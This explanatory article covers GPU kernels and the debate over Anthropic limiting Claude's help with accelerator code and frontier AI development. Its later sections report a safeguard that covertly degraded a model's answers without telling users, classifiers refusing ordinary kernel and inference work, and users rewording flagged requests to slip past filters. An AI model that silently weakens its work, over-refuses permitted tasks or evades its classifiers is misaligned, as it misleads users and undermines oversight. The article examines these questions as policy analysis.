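# Dual-Use Concerns in GPU Kernels and Low-Level Performance Code Written by AI

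## GPU kernels, low-level code and what dual use means

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) in thousands of parallel threads, or streams of instructions. GPUs began as chips for drawing images, but they now do most of the arithmetic in artificial intelligence and much of it in scientific computing. The speed of that arithmetic depends largely on the quality of the kernels. Until recently, specialists wrote kernels by hand. Language models now write them too, often well enough to pass the standard tests, so AI companies have to decide whether to treat this kind of code as sensitive.

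Many kernels use CUDA, which NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming Guide* defines as a parallel computing platform and programming model. CUDA lets programmers write code for NVIDIA's GPUs in languages such as C++ and Python, and it includes a compiler and libraries. Other makers' chips need other tools. "Accelerator" is the general word for any chip that specialises in parallel numerical work.

Kernels are one kind of low-level performance code, which is code written close to the hardware to make a program faster. Other kinds include assembly language, in which each line corresponds roughly to one machine instruction, and vector instructions, which let an ordinary processor add several numbers in a single step. These kinds overlap. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI-written kernels, describes tools for writing kernels that range from PTX, NVIDIA's assembly-like language,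 to libraries that hide much of the hardware. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a user of PTX.

### Adding two arrays

Take two arrays (numbered lists) of a million numbers each, and add them pair by pair. An ordinary processor, or CPU, does this with a loop:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    b[i] = a[i] + b[i];
```

One thread adds the first pair, stores the result and moves to the next. A teaching program from Emory University took 41,079 microseconds to add ten million pairs this way, or about 4 milliseconds per million.

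None of these additions depends on any other, so a kernel can give every pair its own thread:

```
__global__ void add_pair(float *a, float *b, int n) {
    int me = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (me < n) b[me] = a[me] + b[me];
}
```

The kernel has no loop. Instead, every thread runs the same two lines, and the first line works out which pair belongs to that thread. CUDA groups threads into blocks and blocks into a grid, and NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher* puts the limit at 1,024 threads per block. With 256 threads in each block, thread 5 of block 3 computes 3 × 256 + 5 = 773 and adds pair number 773. Adding a million pairs, by which programmers usually mean 1,048,576, takes 4,096 such blocks. The CPU program copies the data into the GPU's memory, launches the kernel, and copies the answer back.

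The kernel needs the line that assigns the pairs when more than one thread runs it. NVIDIA (2017), a tutorial the company has since updated, starts by turning the CPU loop directly into a kernel without that line. This version gives the right answer only with a single thread. With 256 threads, each one adds the whole array, and they all read and write the same memory locations at once. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which thread gets there first.

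Once each thread has its own share of the work, adding threads quickly reduces the running time. The tutorial's timings on NVIDIA's T4 chip were as follows, where speedup means the old running time divided by the new one.

| Version of the kernel | Time | Speedup over one GPU thread |
|---|---|---|
| One thread | 91.8 ms | 1 |
| One block of 256 threads | 2.05 ms | 45 |
| 4,096 blocks of 256 threads | 0.0475 ms | 1,932 |

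The figure of 1,932 overstates the GPU's advantage over a CPU, because its baseline is a single GPU thread, which is far slower than the CPU loop. The fastest kernel is roughly 85 times as fast as the Emory program, which took 4 milliseconds on a CPU. Even that comparison is imprecise, because the machines differ and a compiler set for speed would improve the CPU's time. It also leaves out the time spent copying the arrays to the GPU and back, about 1.04 milliseconds, which is more than twenty times as long as the additions took. A GPU is worth using when a program does a lot of work on the data after copying it over.

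### Why fast kernels are hard to write

The tutorial's first attempt at using many blocks took 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 4.2 for a single block, because the threads kept stalling while their data arrived from the CPU's memory a page at a time. Moving the data to the GPU beforehand cut the time to under 50 microseconds without changing the arithmetic. The kernel was then handling 265 gigabytes a second on a chip whose memory can deliver at most 320. Engineers call this kind of limit the hardware roofline, the fastest speed that a chip's arithmetic and memory limits allow for a given computation. Much of a kernel engineer's work is getting closer to it, and memory is very often the obstacle.

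Memory layout is the most basic problem. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 and fetches data from main memory in pieces of 32 bytes, while a typical number takes up four bytes. As NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* explains, if the 32 threads of a group read 32 neighbouring numbers, the chip fetches four pieces and uses every byte. If the numbers lie 32 bytes or more apart, it fetches a separate piece for each thread, 1,024 bytes in all, and uses 12.5% of them. NVIDIA's *Unlock GPU Performance* measured the effect with two kernels that did the same job, doubling the numbers in an array. The one with the good access pattern read 268 megabytes from main memory, and the other read 2.15 gigabytes.

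Some computations don't naturally access memory in a good pattern, and tiling is the usual remedy. Suppose a kernel has to transpose a large matrix, turning its rows into columns. C++ stores a matrix row by row, so threads reading along a row find their numbers side by side in memory, but when they write those numbers down a column, each lands a full row's length from the last. NVIDIA's guide solves this by cutting the matrix into tiles of 32 by 32 numbers. Each block of threads copies one tile into shared memory, a small, fast on-chip store that the whole block can reach, transposes it there, and writes it out row by row. Both the reads and the writes then use every byte they transfer.

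This remedy requires synchronisation, because threads in a block do not advance in step and some may try to read a number from the tile before another thread has put it there. The programmer has to insert a barrier, an instruction that holds every thread in the block until all of them have reached it. If the barrier is missing, the kernel may still give the right answer most of the time. The width of the tile can cause a subtler problem. Shared memory consists of 32 banks, each of which serves one number at a time, so in a tile exactly 32 numbers wide, a group of threads working down a column will all queue at the same bank. Making the tile 33 numbers wide, with one column that nobody uses, removes the queue. An engineer has to know the chip to see the need for that extra column, since nothing in the mathematics of transposing a matrix suggests it.

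These details also make it easy to introduce kernel bugs without noticing. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) point out in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that a single indexing mistake or race between threads can cause wrong answers, answers that vary from run to run, or failures only on certain inputs, and that ordinary testing can miss all of these.

Fast kernels can arrive years after the methods or hardware they serve. The Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, but FlashAttention, a kernel for its most computationally demanding step, didn't follow until 2022. Ouyang and colleagues note that moving FlashAttention onto NVIDIA's Hopper generation of chips then took two years from the chips' release. Libraries and compilers help only partly. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2026)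 describes hand-tuned libraries as the fastest option, but one that takes immense engineering effort for every operation and every generation of hardware. Compilers that produce kernels automatically save labour, but the results often fall short of what an expert can write.

### Who needs them

AI is the largest user of GPU kernels, since training and running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. NVIDIA's tutorial also lists image and signal processing and physical simulation as work that suits GPUs. A simulation of a fluid or a molecule solves the same few equations at millions of points, at every time step. Many such programs use sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros. Skipping the zeros saves arithmetic but scatters the useful numbers around memory, and Han and colleagues argue that tests built around AI workloads overlook this harder, less regular kind of kernel.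 Graphics programs use kernels too. OptiX, NVIDIA's system for tracing rays of light through a scene, uses CUDA as the language for its shaders, the small programs that work out how a surface looks. Cryptography uses kernels because many of its tasks repeat one short calculation over a vast number of independent inputs, as in the array example.

### A different kind of kernel

The older and better-known use of "kernel" in computing refers to the core of an operating system such as Linux or Windows. An operating-system kernel controls memory and hardware, decides what each program may access, and runs with more authority than any other software on the machine. A GPU kernel has no such authority. It is a function that an ordinary program launches, and a mistake in it will typically spoil that program's results or crash it.

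The two meanings of "kernel" cause confusion in arguments about AI and security. When security researchers report a "kernel exploit", they nearly always mean an attack on an operating-system kernel. A model's skill at such attacks is little evidence of whether it can write fast matrix code, and vice versa. The GPU driver, the software that lets programs use the chip, connects the two kinds of kernel because part of it runs inside the operating-system kernel. A flaw in that part is an operating-system security problem, whatever the GPU kernels compute.

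### Dual use and uplift

Something is dual use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The term comes from export control, where it covers goods with civil and military uses, and AI companies now apply it to knowledge and code. It is a weak test on its own for what to restrict, because it also covers compilers and text editors, which nobody proposes to withhold. The label matters when the harmful use is serious and restriction would hinder that use more than legitimate ones.

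Uplift gives the label some content. It means how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools already available, so it depends heavily on what those tools are. NVIDIA's free CUDA Toolkit includes cuBLAS, a library of expertly tuned kernels for matrix multiplication, so a model that writes a decent matrix multiplication kernel for an NVIDIA chip gives its user hardly any uplift. The same model could give a great deal to someone with an unusual operation, or a new chip for which nobody has yet written a library. Uplift also depends on the person, since a kernel that would save an expert an afternoon might be one that a novice couldn't write at all without the model. A model can therefore be very good at a task and still provide little uplift, and a benchmark score that reports only the model's performance doesn't show how much it provides.

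### Three reasons for concern

The most direct dual-use concern about GPU kernels is that faster ones may speed up AI development. Training a large model takes a great deal of GPU time, and faster kernels allow more training on the same chips and shorten research. Stanford's *KernelBench* project page describes a hypothetical researcher whose new attention mechanism should be more efficient, but whose prototype runs five times slower than the standard one until someone spends weeks writing kernels for it. The page presents help with this work as a benefit, which it is for most users, but the same help also reaches developers who have weak safeguards or who would otherwise have fallen behind for lack of chips. The size of the effect depends on how much of AI development is held up by slow or missing kernels, which is hard to infer from the speed of any one kernel.

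A second concern is that a model that becomes good at low-level programming may also become better at finding and abusing vulnerabilities in other people's code. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that somebody can abuse, and an exploit is code that abuses it. Many of the most serious vulnerabilities are mistakes about memory, such as writing past the end of an array, or about timing, such as two threads touching the same data in the wrong order. Kernel engineers routinely have to avoid the same mistakes. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Martínez and Sorensen write that faults in kernels on shared GPUs "may intersect" with known attacks on GPU memory and caches, but this concerns bugs in kernels and does not show that practice at writing kernels makes a model a better attacker. Most of the measured gains in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks come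 from other kinds of work.

In a few cases the kernel itself is the tool that does the harm. Password recovery is the standard example. A well-run service stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and impractical to reverse. Recovering a password therefore means guessing it, hashing the guess, and comparing the result with the stored hash. Each guess is independent of the others, so a GPU can try huge numbers of them in parallel. The same kernel can be used by an owner locked out of an old archive, a company checking whether its staff choose weak passwords, or a thief with a stolen database. The difference is whether the person has a right to the data. Free programs of this kind have existed for years, so an AI-written version may add little to what people can already do.

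There are three competing positions on what AI companies should do. The first is to limit some of the help that models give with accelerator code, especially with work that would speed up the building of leading AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already applies such limits. The second is to leave kernel engineering open to everyone, because it is ordinary engineering with wide benefits and the gain from restricting it is uncertain. The third is to restrict only attack tools, such as working exploits and password-stealing programs, and leave performance code alone however fast it runs. The choice depends partly on values and partly on facts: how good the generated kernels are, whether faster kernels speed up AI development, how much AI models add to what attackers can already do, and whether a company can tell a harmful request from an ordinary one.

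## The case for limiting AI help with accelerator code

Anthropic already limits some of the help that its most capable Claude models give with accelerator code. The limits are part of a wider set of rules that Anthropic calls its frontier LLM development safeguards. Frontier LLMs are the most capable large language models of the day. Anthropic made these rules because it worries about what other companies might build with Claude's help. It has separate safeguards, made for different reasons, that cover requests for cyberattack tools.

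### Why Anthropic limits this help

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the general form of this argument. The company judged the direct risks from its own models low, but cautioned that building powerful models may indirectly help other developers build theirs sooner, possibly with fewer precautions. Those developers could train their models on Claude's answers (distillation), use leaked secrets, or infer from Claude's abilities which lines of research work. Anthropic's commercial success could also draw more money into AI, and its advance orders for computing capacity could lead suppliers to build more of it.

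Help with engineering was missing from that list, but it appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company released in June. A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gives Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a few vetted partners.

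The argument is that a capable enough model shortens the work of building the next powerful model, and that some people who would use it this way have weaker safeguards than Anthropic. The world would then get more dangerous systems sooner, with less protection around them. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude, but the terms restrain only customers who intend to follow them, while safety classifiers, which automatically flag risky requests, apply to everyone. Anthropic therefore argues that enforcing the rule with classifiers "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

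There is good evidence that contracts alone don't keep determined users out. Claude has never been officially sold in China, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026), yet developers there buy access through resellers, sometimes for a tenth of the list price. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil it. A reseller can hide who the customer is but still has to pass on the question, so checking the question can work where checking the customer fails. The accusation concerned distillation, however, and does not show that anyone was using Claude to write kernels.

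The argument is weaker in its assumption that speeding up other developers raises the overall risk, which Anthropic concedes in the *Risk Report* isn't obvious. Faster progress leaves less time to study systems that are advanced enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, less time to improve safety practices, and less time for governments to regulate. But it may preserve the lead that democracies now hold over authoritarian states. It also makes very advanced AI more likely to arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less prone to produce dangerous goals, and before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could speed up even more sharply.

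Those doubts are about faster AI development in general, and withholding help from particular developers is a narrower step. The point about democracies even supports withholding help from developers in authoritarian states, but it gives no reason to withhold it from another American company.

In the system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research, and it found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It also said it was uncertain how severe the risks of acceleration are. The model could still help a small laboratory with no kernel specialists more than it helps Anthropic. How much such help speeds up AI development as a whole still has to be measured.

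### From a hidden limit to a visible one

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of 9 June, described new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of them flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, would answer in Fable 5's place, and Anthropic would tell the user. The company said this arrangement, called fallback, happened in less than 5% of sessions.

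The announcement left out frontier LLM development. Anthropic covered that subject only in the system card, on page 13 of 319, and the safeguard worked differently. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied the original wording onto his blog the next day. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, and users would see no notice. It would go on answering, but less well. Anthropic listed three methods that it might use:

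- prompt modification, which means changing the text of a request before the model processes it;
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it writes;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small set of additional or selected values and leaving the rest alone.

The company estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The numbers are small because few customers work on frontier models, but the effect on those few could be large. If they sent as much traffic as the average customer, the limits would affect about three in ten of their requests. They probably send much more than that, so the share would be smaller. The 5% figure is not comparable because it counts whole sessions and covers other subjects.

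Researchers noticed the passage within hours, and many objected more to the secrecy than to the safeguards themselves. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to its visible cybersecurity and biology filters and was consistent in applying them, but he called the hidden limits the damaging part. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that the company would make the limits visible and had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

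Anthropic explained the trade-off between visible and hidden safeguards in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a flagged request until it gets through. The classifier therefore has to catch many variations on a forbidden request, and it will also flag some harmless ones. People can't probe a hidden safeguard this way because they don't know when it has acted. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could target it more narrowly, flag few harmless requests, and release the model sooner.

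By Anthropic's own account, the change made the safeguard less precise. Its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden version, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for the visible one.

Anthropic published a corrected system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now fall back to the latest Opus model, as they did for the other subjects. The company also replaced an opening phrase that Willison had quoted, about recent models' ability to accelerate their own development, with a more general concern about the pace of AI development.

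On 12 June Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government issued an export control directive against them. Anthropic has since restored access. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the company's work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The limits on frontier LLM development stayed in place after the model returned.

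### Which work the safeguards cover

In the system card, Anthropic gave three examples of covered work: building pretraining pipelines, the software that feeds enormous amounts of data to a model in the first and longest stage of its training; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads a training run over many chips; and the design of machine learning (ML) accelerators, the chips themselves. It said its classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research.

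Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists "kernel development for certain non-standard chips" alongside distributed training and accelerator design. It does not define "non-standard" or name any chip. On the plainest reading, an ordinary CUDA kernel for a common NVIDIA GPU falls outside the rule, although Anthropic does not say so.

Uplift is a plausible reason to draw the line there. NVIDIA's free libraries leave a model little to add on its chips, but the owner of an unusual chip may have no such library. Without a model that writes good kernels, that owner might not be able to use the chip for training at all. The same applies to a start-up with a new design or a university group with experimental hardware, and both may be nowhere near building a frontier model.

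The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and the contents of connected services. Code already in a kernel engineer's project folder could therefore trigger a fallback, whatever the engineer asked. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model then answers, the user sees a notice, and Opus stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Software that calls the model through Anthropic's API receives a refusal with a reason, and its developer has to set up any fallback in advance.

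Anthropic charges customers for requests that its classifiers for frontier LLM development, biology or distillation block before the model has written anything. The company says that charging discourages coordinated attempts to wear down the safeguards, and that these three classifiers had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Its help page does not give the rates, so an engineer who pays for a mistaken refusal cannot judge how unusual the mistake is.

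### Differences between models

The rule does not apply to every Claude model, as the help pages and product page show.

| Model | Limits on frontier LLM development | Kernel work that Anthropic names | Which model answers a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | No | None | Not applicable |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | "certain ML accelerators" | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Yes | "certain non-standard chips" | An Opus model |
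| Fable 5.2 | Not mentioned on the product page | None | Not stated |

Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it matches safeguards to each model's capabilities. That would explain why Opus 5.5 has the limits and the weaker Opus 5 does not. The wording for Opus 5.5 omits "non-standard" and refers only to certain accelerators, which could mean a wider rule or a looser description of the same one.

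When a kernel request to Opus 5.5 triggers the safeguard, the user gets an answer from Opus 5, which has no restriction on this work. The user loses only the difference in quality between the two models. If Opus 5 writes nearly as good a kernel for the chip in question, the safeguard will barely slow anyone down. It will matter most for kernels that only the strongest models can write. A general claim that Anthropic blocks kernel development would therefore be wrong.

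It is unclear whether Anthropic still limits help with frontier LLM development in Fable 5.2, the newest Fable release. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but doesn't mention frontier LLM development or kernels. It also promotes the model for machine learning research, including running experiments and improving a system's scores over many rounds. These omissions are weak evidence either way, because the launch announcement for Fable 5 also left out the limits when they were already in force, and the Fable 5.2 page also omits distillation, which Anthropic has guarded against on each of its recent leading models.

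### Whether Chinese laboratories are the target

Several outside observers have interpreted the safeguards as aimed at Chinese AI developers. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, inferred from the system card that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models. The Next Web went further, presenting all the Fable 5 restrictions as an effort to keep Chinese laboratories out. It quoted Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who had told the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own work with Anthropic's latest model.

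Anthropic has given some grounds for this reading. Its launch announcement described earlier attempts to distil Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries, and its *Risk Report* listed the lead of democracies among the things worth preserving. According to Timewell, a Japanese company that publishes on technology, Anthropic later named seven Chinese developers in a September 2026 report on distillation, and China's foreign ministry called similar American accusations a smear.

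Nearly all of this evidence concerns distillation, for which Anthropic has a separate classifier. Distilling Claude means collecting its answers as training material, which a laboratory doesn't need to do to get Claude's help with a faster kernel. Anthropic did not name any country in its stated reasons for limiting the engineering help. The Next Web also wrongly reported that, at launch, Fable 5 quietly passed these requests to Opus 4.8. Chan's comment was a forecast made within days of the release, and he offered no measurement of what Chinese developers could still do.

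The phrase about non-standard chips is consistent with the same reading but does not confirm it. A laboratory that could not buy NVIDIA's best chips would need new kernels for the chips it used instead, but so would an American company that had designed its own chip to save money. Without a list of the chips, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic had the first user in mind, the second, or both.

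### The commercial objection

Slowing down rivals is also good for business. Anthropic sells access to its models, its terms already forbid customers from building competing ones, and it called the original limits "competitive use safeguards" in the system card. The Next Web noted that the company had filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of $965 billion, shortly before introducing those limits. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said that the hidden version strengthened the claim that companies use talk of AI safety to justify monopoly. His remark, which Goldman quoted, was about secrecy, but the suspicion remains now that the limits are visible.

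In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that competition might be part of the motive, perhaps most of it, but that a company may still legitimately decline to help others build frontier models with its product. In his view the serious mistake was hiding the limits, and Anthropic had corrected that within 48 hours. This is a good defence of the company's right to set the rule, but it gives less support to the claim that the rule makes anyone safer. That claim depends on the argument about other developers' safeguards, which could be sound even if Anthropic also profits from the rule.

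The rule's design gives mixed evidence about its motive. A company that cared only about hampering competitors would have little reason to leave Opus 5 unrestricted, or to let it answer requests that Opus 5.5 refuses. But if safety were the only concern, the rule would probably distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and Anthropic has announced no exemption for rivals whose safeguards match its own.

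Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, raised a harder problem that does not depend on motive. Anthropic still uses its best model for its own frontier research while limiting what others can do with it, so the frontier keeps advancing, he argued, and the imbalance of power grows. Anthropic would presumably answer that progress is safer in the hands of a developer with strong safeguards. That supports restricting the help careless developers get. It is much less convincing as a case for slowing AI development overall, the concern the company put first in the revised system card, because the limits do not slow Anthropic itself. The company had also acknowledged in the *Risk Report* that its own success speeds up the whole industry by attracting investment and expanding the supply of computing power.

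Anthropic could address part of this criticism by extending its verification programmes. The published ones give vetted security teams and life scientists looser safeguards in their own fields, but none covers accelerator work. A new programme could ask accelerator developers to show what precautions they take before granting them full access. Anthropic would then have to judge its competitors' safety practices, and they would have to trust it to do so fairly.

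## The case for leaving kernel engineering unrestricted

Few of the people who criticized Anthropic's limits in June 2026 were writing about kernels. Most objected to limits on AI research in general, and some did not ask Anthropic to remove them. Nathan Lambert accepted that the company had the right to protect its models, and Dean Ball directed his criticism at the secrecy. The complaint closest to kernel work came from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, which said that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference (running trained models), according to The Next Web. The case for leaving kernel engineering unrestricted therefore draws on arguments from a wider dispute, some of which apply to kernels better than others.

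### Ordinary work with large benefits

Tuned kernels save hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more worldwide, according to a rough estimate in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The estimate covers all optimised kernels, most of which people wrote by hand, so it indicates the value of kernel engineering as a whole rather than AI's contribution. Faster kernels should also save energy, because a chip that finishes a job sooner can start another or stand idle. The energy saving is usually smaller than the speedup, since a well-tuned kernel keeps more of the chip busy and the chip draws more power while it runs.

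Much of the remaining performance gain lies in kernels that nobody has time to write. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, have built an AI system that writes GPU kernels. Their announcement, *KernelFalcon*, explains that teams can rarely tune each operation by hand for every data shape, number format and chip generation. AI models can do this tuning, including for hardware that specialists tend to neglect. Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* reports average speedups of 1.24 on one version of the KernelBench problems and 1.87 on an earlier version. (Metal is Apple's counterpart to CUDA.) A speedup of 1.24 cuts running time by about a fifth, and one of 1.87 cuts it by nearly half. These are the company's own measurements, and the gap between them shows how much the average depends on the choice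 of test problems.

If kernels took less work to write, tests of new ideas would also be fairer. The KernelBench project page describes a hypothetical researcher whose new attention mechanism is better than the old one but looks worse until someone tunes it. Hardware comparisons can have a similar problem. SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark called AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents on different chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* describes how NVIDIA's older Hopper chips struggled to run Kimi K3, partly because the model is very large and partly because nobody had written the custom kernels Hopper needed for it. The same chips had performed well on an earlier model, DeepSeek R1, after engineers spent a long time tuning for it.

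Anyone reading the K3 results without that background would blame the hardware for the whole gap. Researchers can make the same mistake with a new model design and drop a good idea because its prototype is slow. If they could get a decent kernel in an afternoon, their results would depend less on the size of their engineering team.

Some evidence suggests that AI already lets small teams do more. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes how a team of two and a half engineers used AI agents when new models came out. The agents set up the tests, traced errors in the open-source programs that run the models, and drafted repairs, including a fix to a kernel for DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis said the team could not have worked this fast three to six months earlier. But the engineers were already skilled. They guided the agents, had help from the people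 who maintain the software, and left the hardest work to specialists at the chip companies and elsewhere. Their experience is better evidence of how much a few skilled people can cover than of whether a novice can now program a GPU.

Anthropic's limits don't affect most of this work. By 1 July, AINews (2026), a daily digest of posts about AI, had relayed a claim from Google's Gemma team that kernels written with Fable 5 let Gemma 4, one of Google's openly available models, produce 255 tokens (pieces of words) a second on Apple's M4, a non-NVIDIA chip. The kernels ran through WebGPU, the interface that gives web pages access to a graphics processor. These benefits are a good reason to oppose a general restriction on kernel writing, which Anthropic has not proposed, but a weaker reason to oppose a rule that covers only some chips.

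METR's work also supports part of Anthropic's worry. After estimating the savings, METR adds that tuned kernels let companies train larger and more capable models on the chips they already have, and it cites DeepSeek-V3 as a recent example. The same improvement that saves a hospital's software team money gives a careless AI developer extra training. A critic who says kernel help is very valuable to ordinary engineers has to accept that it could be valuable to that developer too.

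### Who bears the limits

Many critics thought the limits would fall on the wrong people. The Next Web quoted Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, telling *Wired* that Anthropic seemed to be saying "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research". Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's project to develop an AI scientist, warned that concentrating these capabilities in a few hands slows science. Goldman quoted his joke that Claude would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of Alzheimer's research.

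Jonathon Ready, a small developer who runs a travel app, trained two of its components himself: an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings, and a reranker, which puts search results in a better order. He has also adapted CLIP, a model that links images to text and that he says was frontier research five years ago. He argued that companies like his now do work that only AI laboratories used to do, and that Anthropic's three examples of covered work do not draw a clear line between the two.

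Ready's projects are far from the system card's examples, which are about training the largest models and designing chips. He also misread Anthropic's estimate as 0.03% of developers, when it was 0.03% of traffic. His point about the moving line is harder to dismiss. "Frontier" is relative to what everyone else is doing, so a classifier that recognises today's frontier techniques will catch ordinary product work in a few years unless Anthropic keeps updating it.

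Although the limits affect a small share of traffic, they could still fall mainly on the few academic groups that train large models. Anthropic did not break down the affected organisations into large laboratories, start-ups and universities. Under the visible version, these groups still get an answer from an Opus model, so they lose some quality but keep access.

*A Fable about the future of power*, from the newsletter Transformer, adds detail to Jeremy Howard's complaint that Anthropic uses its best model itself while limiting others. It reports that Anthropic's researchers automate much of their work with Fable and Mythos, and it calls access to the best current model a strategic asset because developers use it to build the next one. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a column from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the rule to Microsoft forbidding customers to write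 competing software with its tools. The columnist, formerly of Google Brain, adds that Anthropic benefited from open research, including the Transformer design that Google Brain published.

The comparison with Microsoft counts against a purely commercial rule, but it does not answer the safety argument, because a rival spreadsheet does not endanger anyone. The appeal to open research is stronger, and it has had consequences among GPU programmers. AINews (2026) reported in June that Mark Saroufim had proposed a "Researcher Reciprocity License" and moved the datasets of GPU MODE, a community for people who write GPU code, onto it. He was reacting to a sense that leading laboratories profit from open work while restricting access to their own. If other communities do the same, AI companies and everyone else may have less public kernel code to train on.

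Transformer also relays an argument for letting one company keep a lead. A developer that is far ahead can pause, and use some of its computing power for safety research, without being overtaken. The newsletter argues that Anthropic's motives are impossible to know and that the better question is who should decide on access. It doesn't answer that question, and it concedes that a government order to sell to competitors would also have drawbacks.

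Removing the limits would still leave small teams at a disadvantage to large ones. An agent that writes kernels has to run them to see whether they are fast, so a team needs GPUs as well as a good model. Shan and colleagues report that one engineer may now run dozens of agents at once, and that this has worsened a shortage of test machines even inside AMD, which makes GPUs. A laboratory with ten thousand spare chips will get more out of the same unrestricted model than a university department with eight. The department would still be better off with open access than with none.

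Lambert's argument is about safety as well as fairness. He wrote in Interconnects that the users Anthropic dismissed as a small percentage include the people who study and spread AI outside the leading companies, and that the technology cannot stay safe without them. He also doubts that one private company could control something so powerful for long, since governments will want either to control it or to see it open. This is a good reason to exempt researchers who publish their work, but it has less to do with kernels for unusual chips, which safety researchers will seldom need to write.

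### Doubt about every answer

The original, hidden safeguard did particular harm because it made failures hard to interpret. When Claude gave bad advice about a training pipeline, Ready pointed out, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the model was confused, the developer had given it poor context, or a policy had weakened the answer.

A hidden limit would do more harm to kernels than to most code, because a slow kernel produces no error message. Suppose such a limit led Fable 5 to write a kernel that ran at half the speed the chip allowed. The results would be correct, so the engineer would have no reason to suspect anything and might decide that the chip was a bad purchase or the model design inefficient. An engineer who worked out the hardware roofline would see that the kernel was slower than it could be, but not why. This example is hypothetical, and Anthropic withdrew the hidden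 version of the limit before outsiders had much chance to measure its effect on code.

The same doubt applies to research on the models themselves. Understanding AI reported worries that academics could no longer benchmark Fable 5 properly. A test of its kernel writing would have measured the model and the safeguard together, without showing how much each contributed. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" about accelerator design to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He believed the company had never announced anything like this before.

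Lambert went further and called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned". Researchers normally use the word for a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, but here the developer had chosen the behaviour. He worried that a company willing to weaken answers in secret could one day have a model quietly interfere with a workplace it judged unsafe, though he added that Anthropic had not done this.

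SemiAnalysis's complaint shows how hard it was to identify the cause of the problem. The system card's three examples do not include inference, so either the safeguard covered more than the examples suggested or the model had done a poor job. The Next Web reported the complaint in one sentence, without an example, and SemiAnalysis had no notice from Anthropic to cite.

AINews collected launch-day posts from users who said that Fable 5 had flagged questions about inference optimisation and about PTX, which resembles assembly code. The limits on frontier LLM development showed no notice at that time, so any notice these users saw must have come from another classifier. It may have been the one for cybersecurity, since people who look for vulnerabilities also read a lot of assembly code. Some of the trouble that kernel engineers have with AI models may therefore come from safeguards unrelated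 to kernels.

Anthropic's switch to a visible fallback answered most of this argument. Lambert had asked why the company did not use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in other fields, and the next day it said it would. In a note added to his post, he praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair trust. Users still have to trust Anthropic that no hidden limits remain, but they learned about the hidden one from its own system card, which a company set on concealing the policy would not have published. The episode is a strong argument for telling users when a limit applies, even if that causes more false alarms, but a much weaker argument for abolishing the limits.

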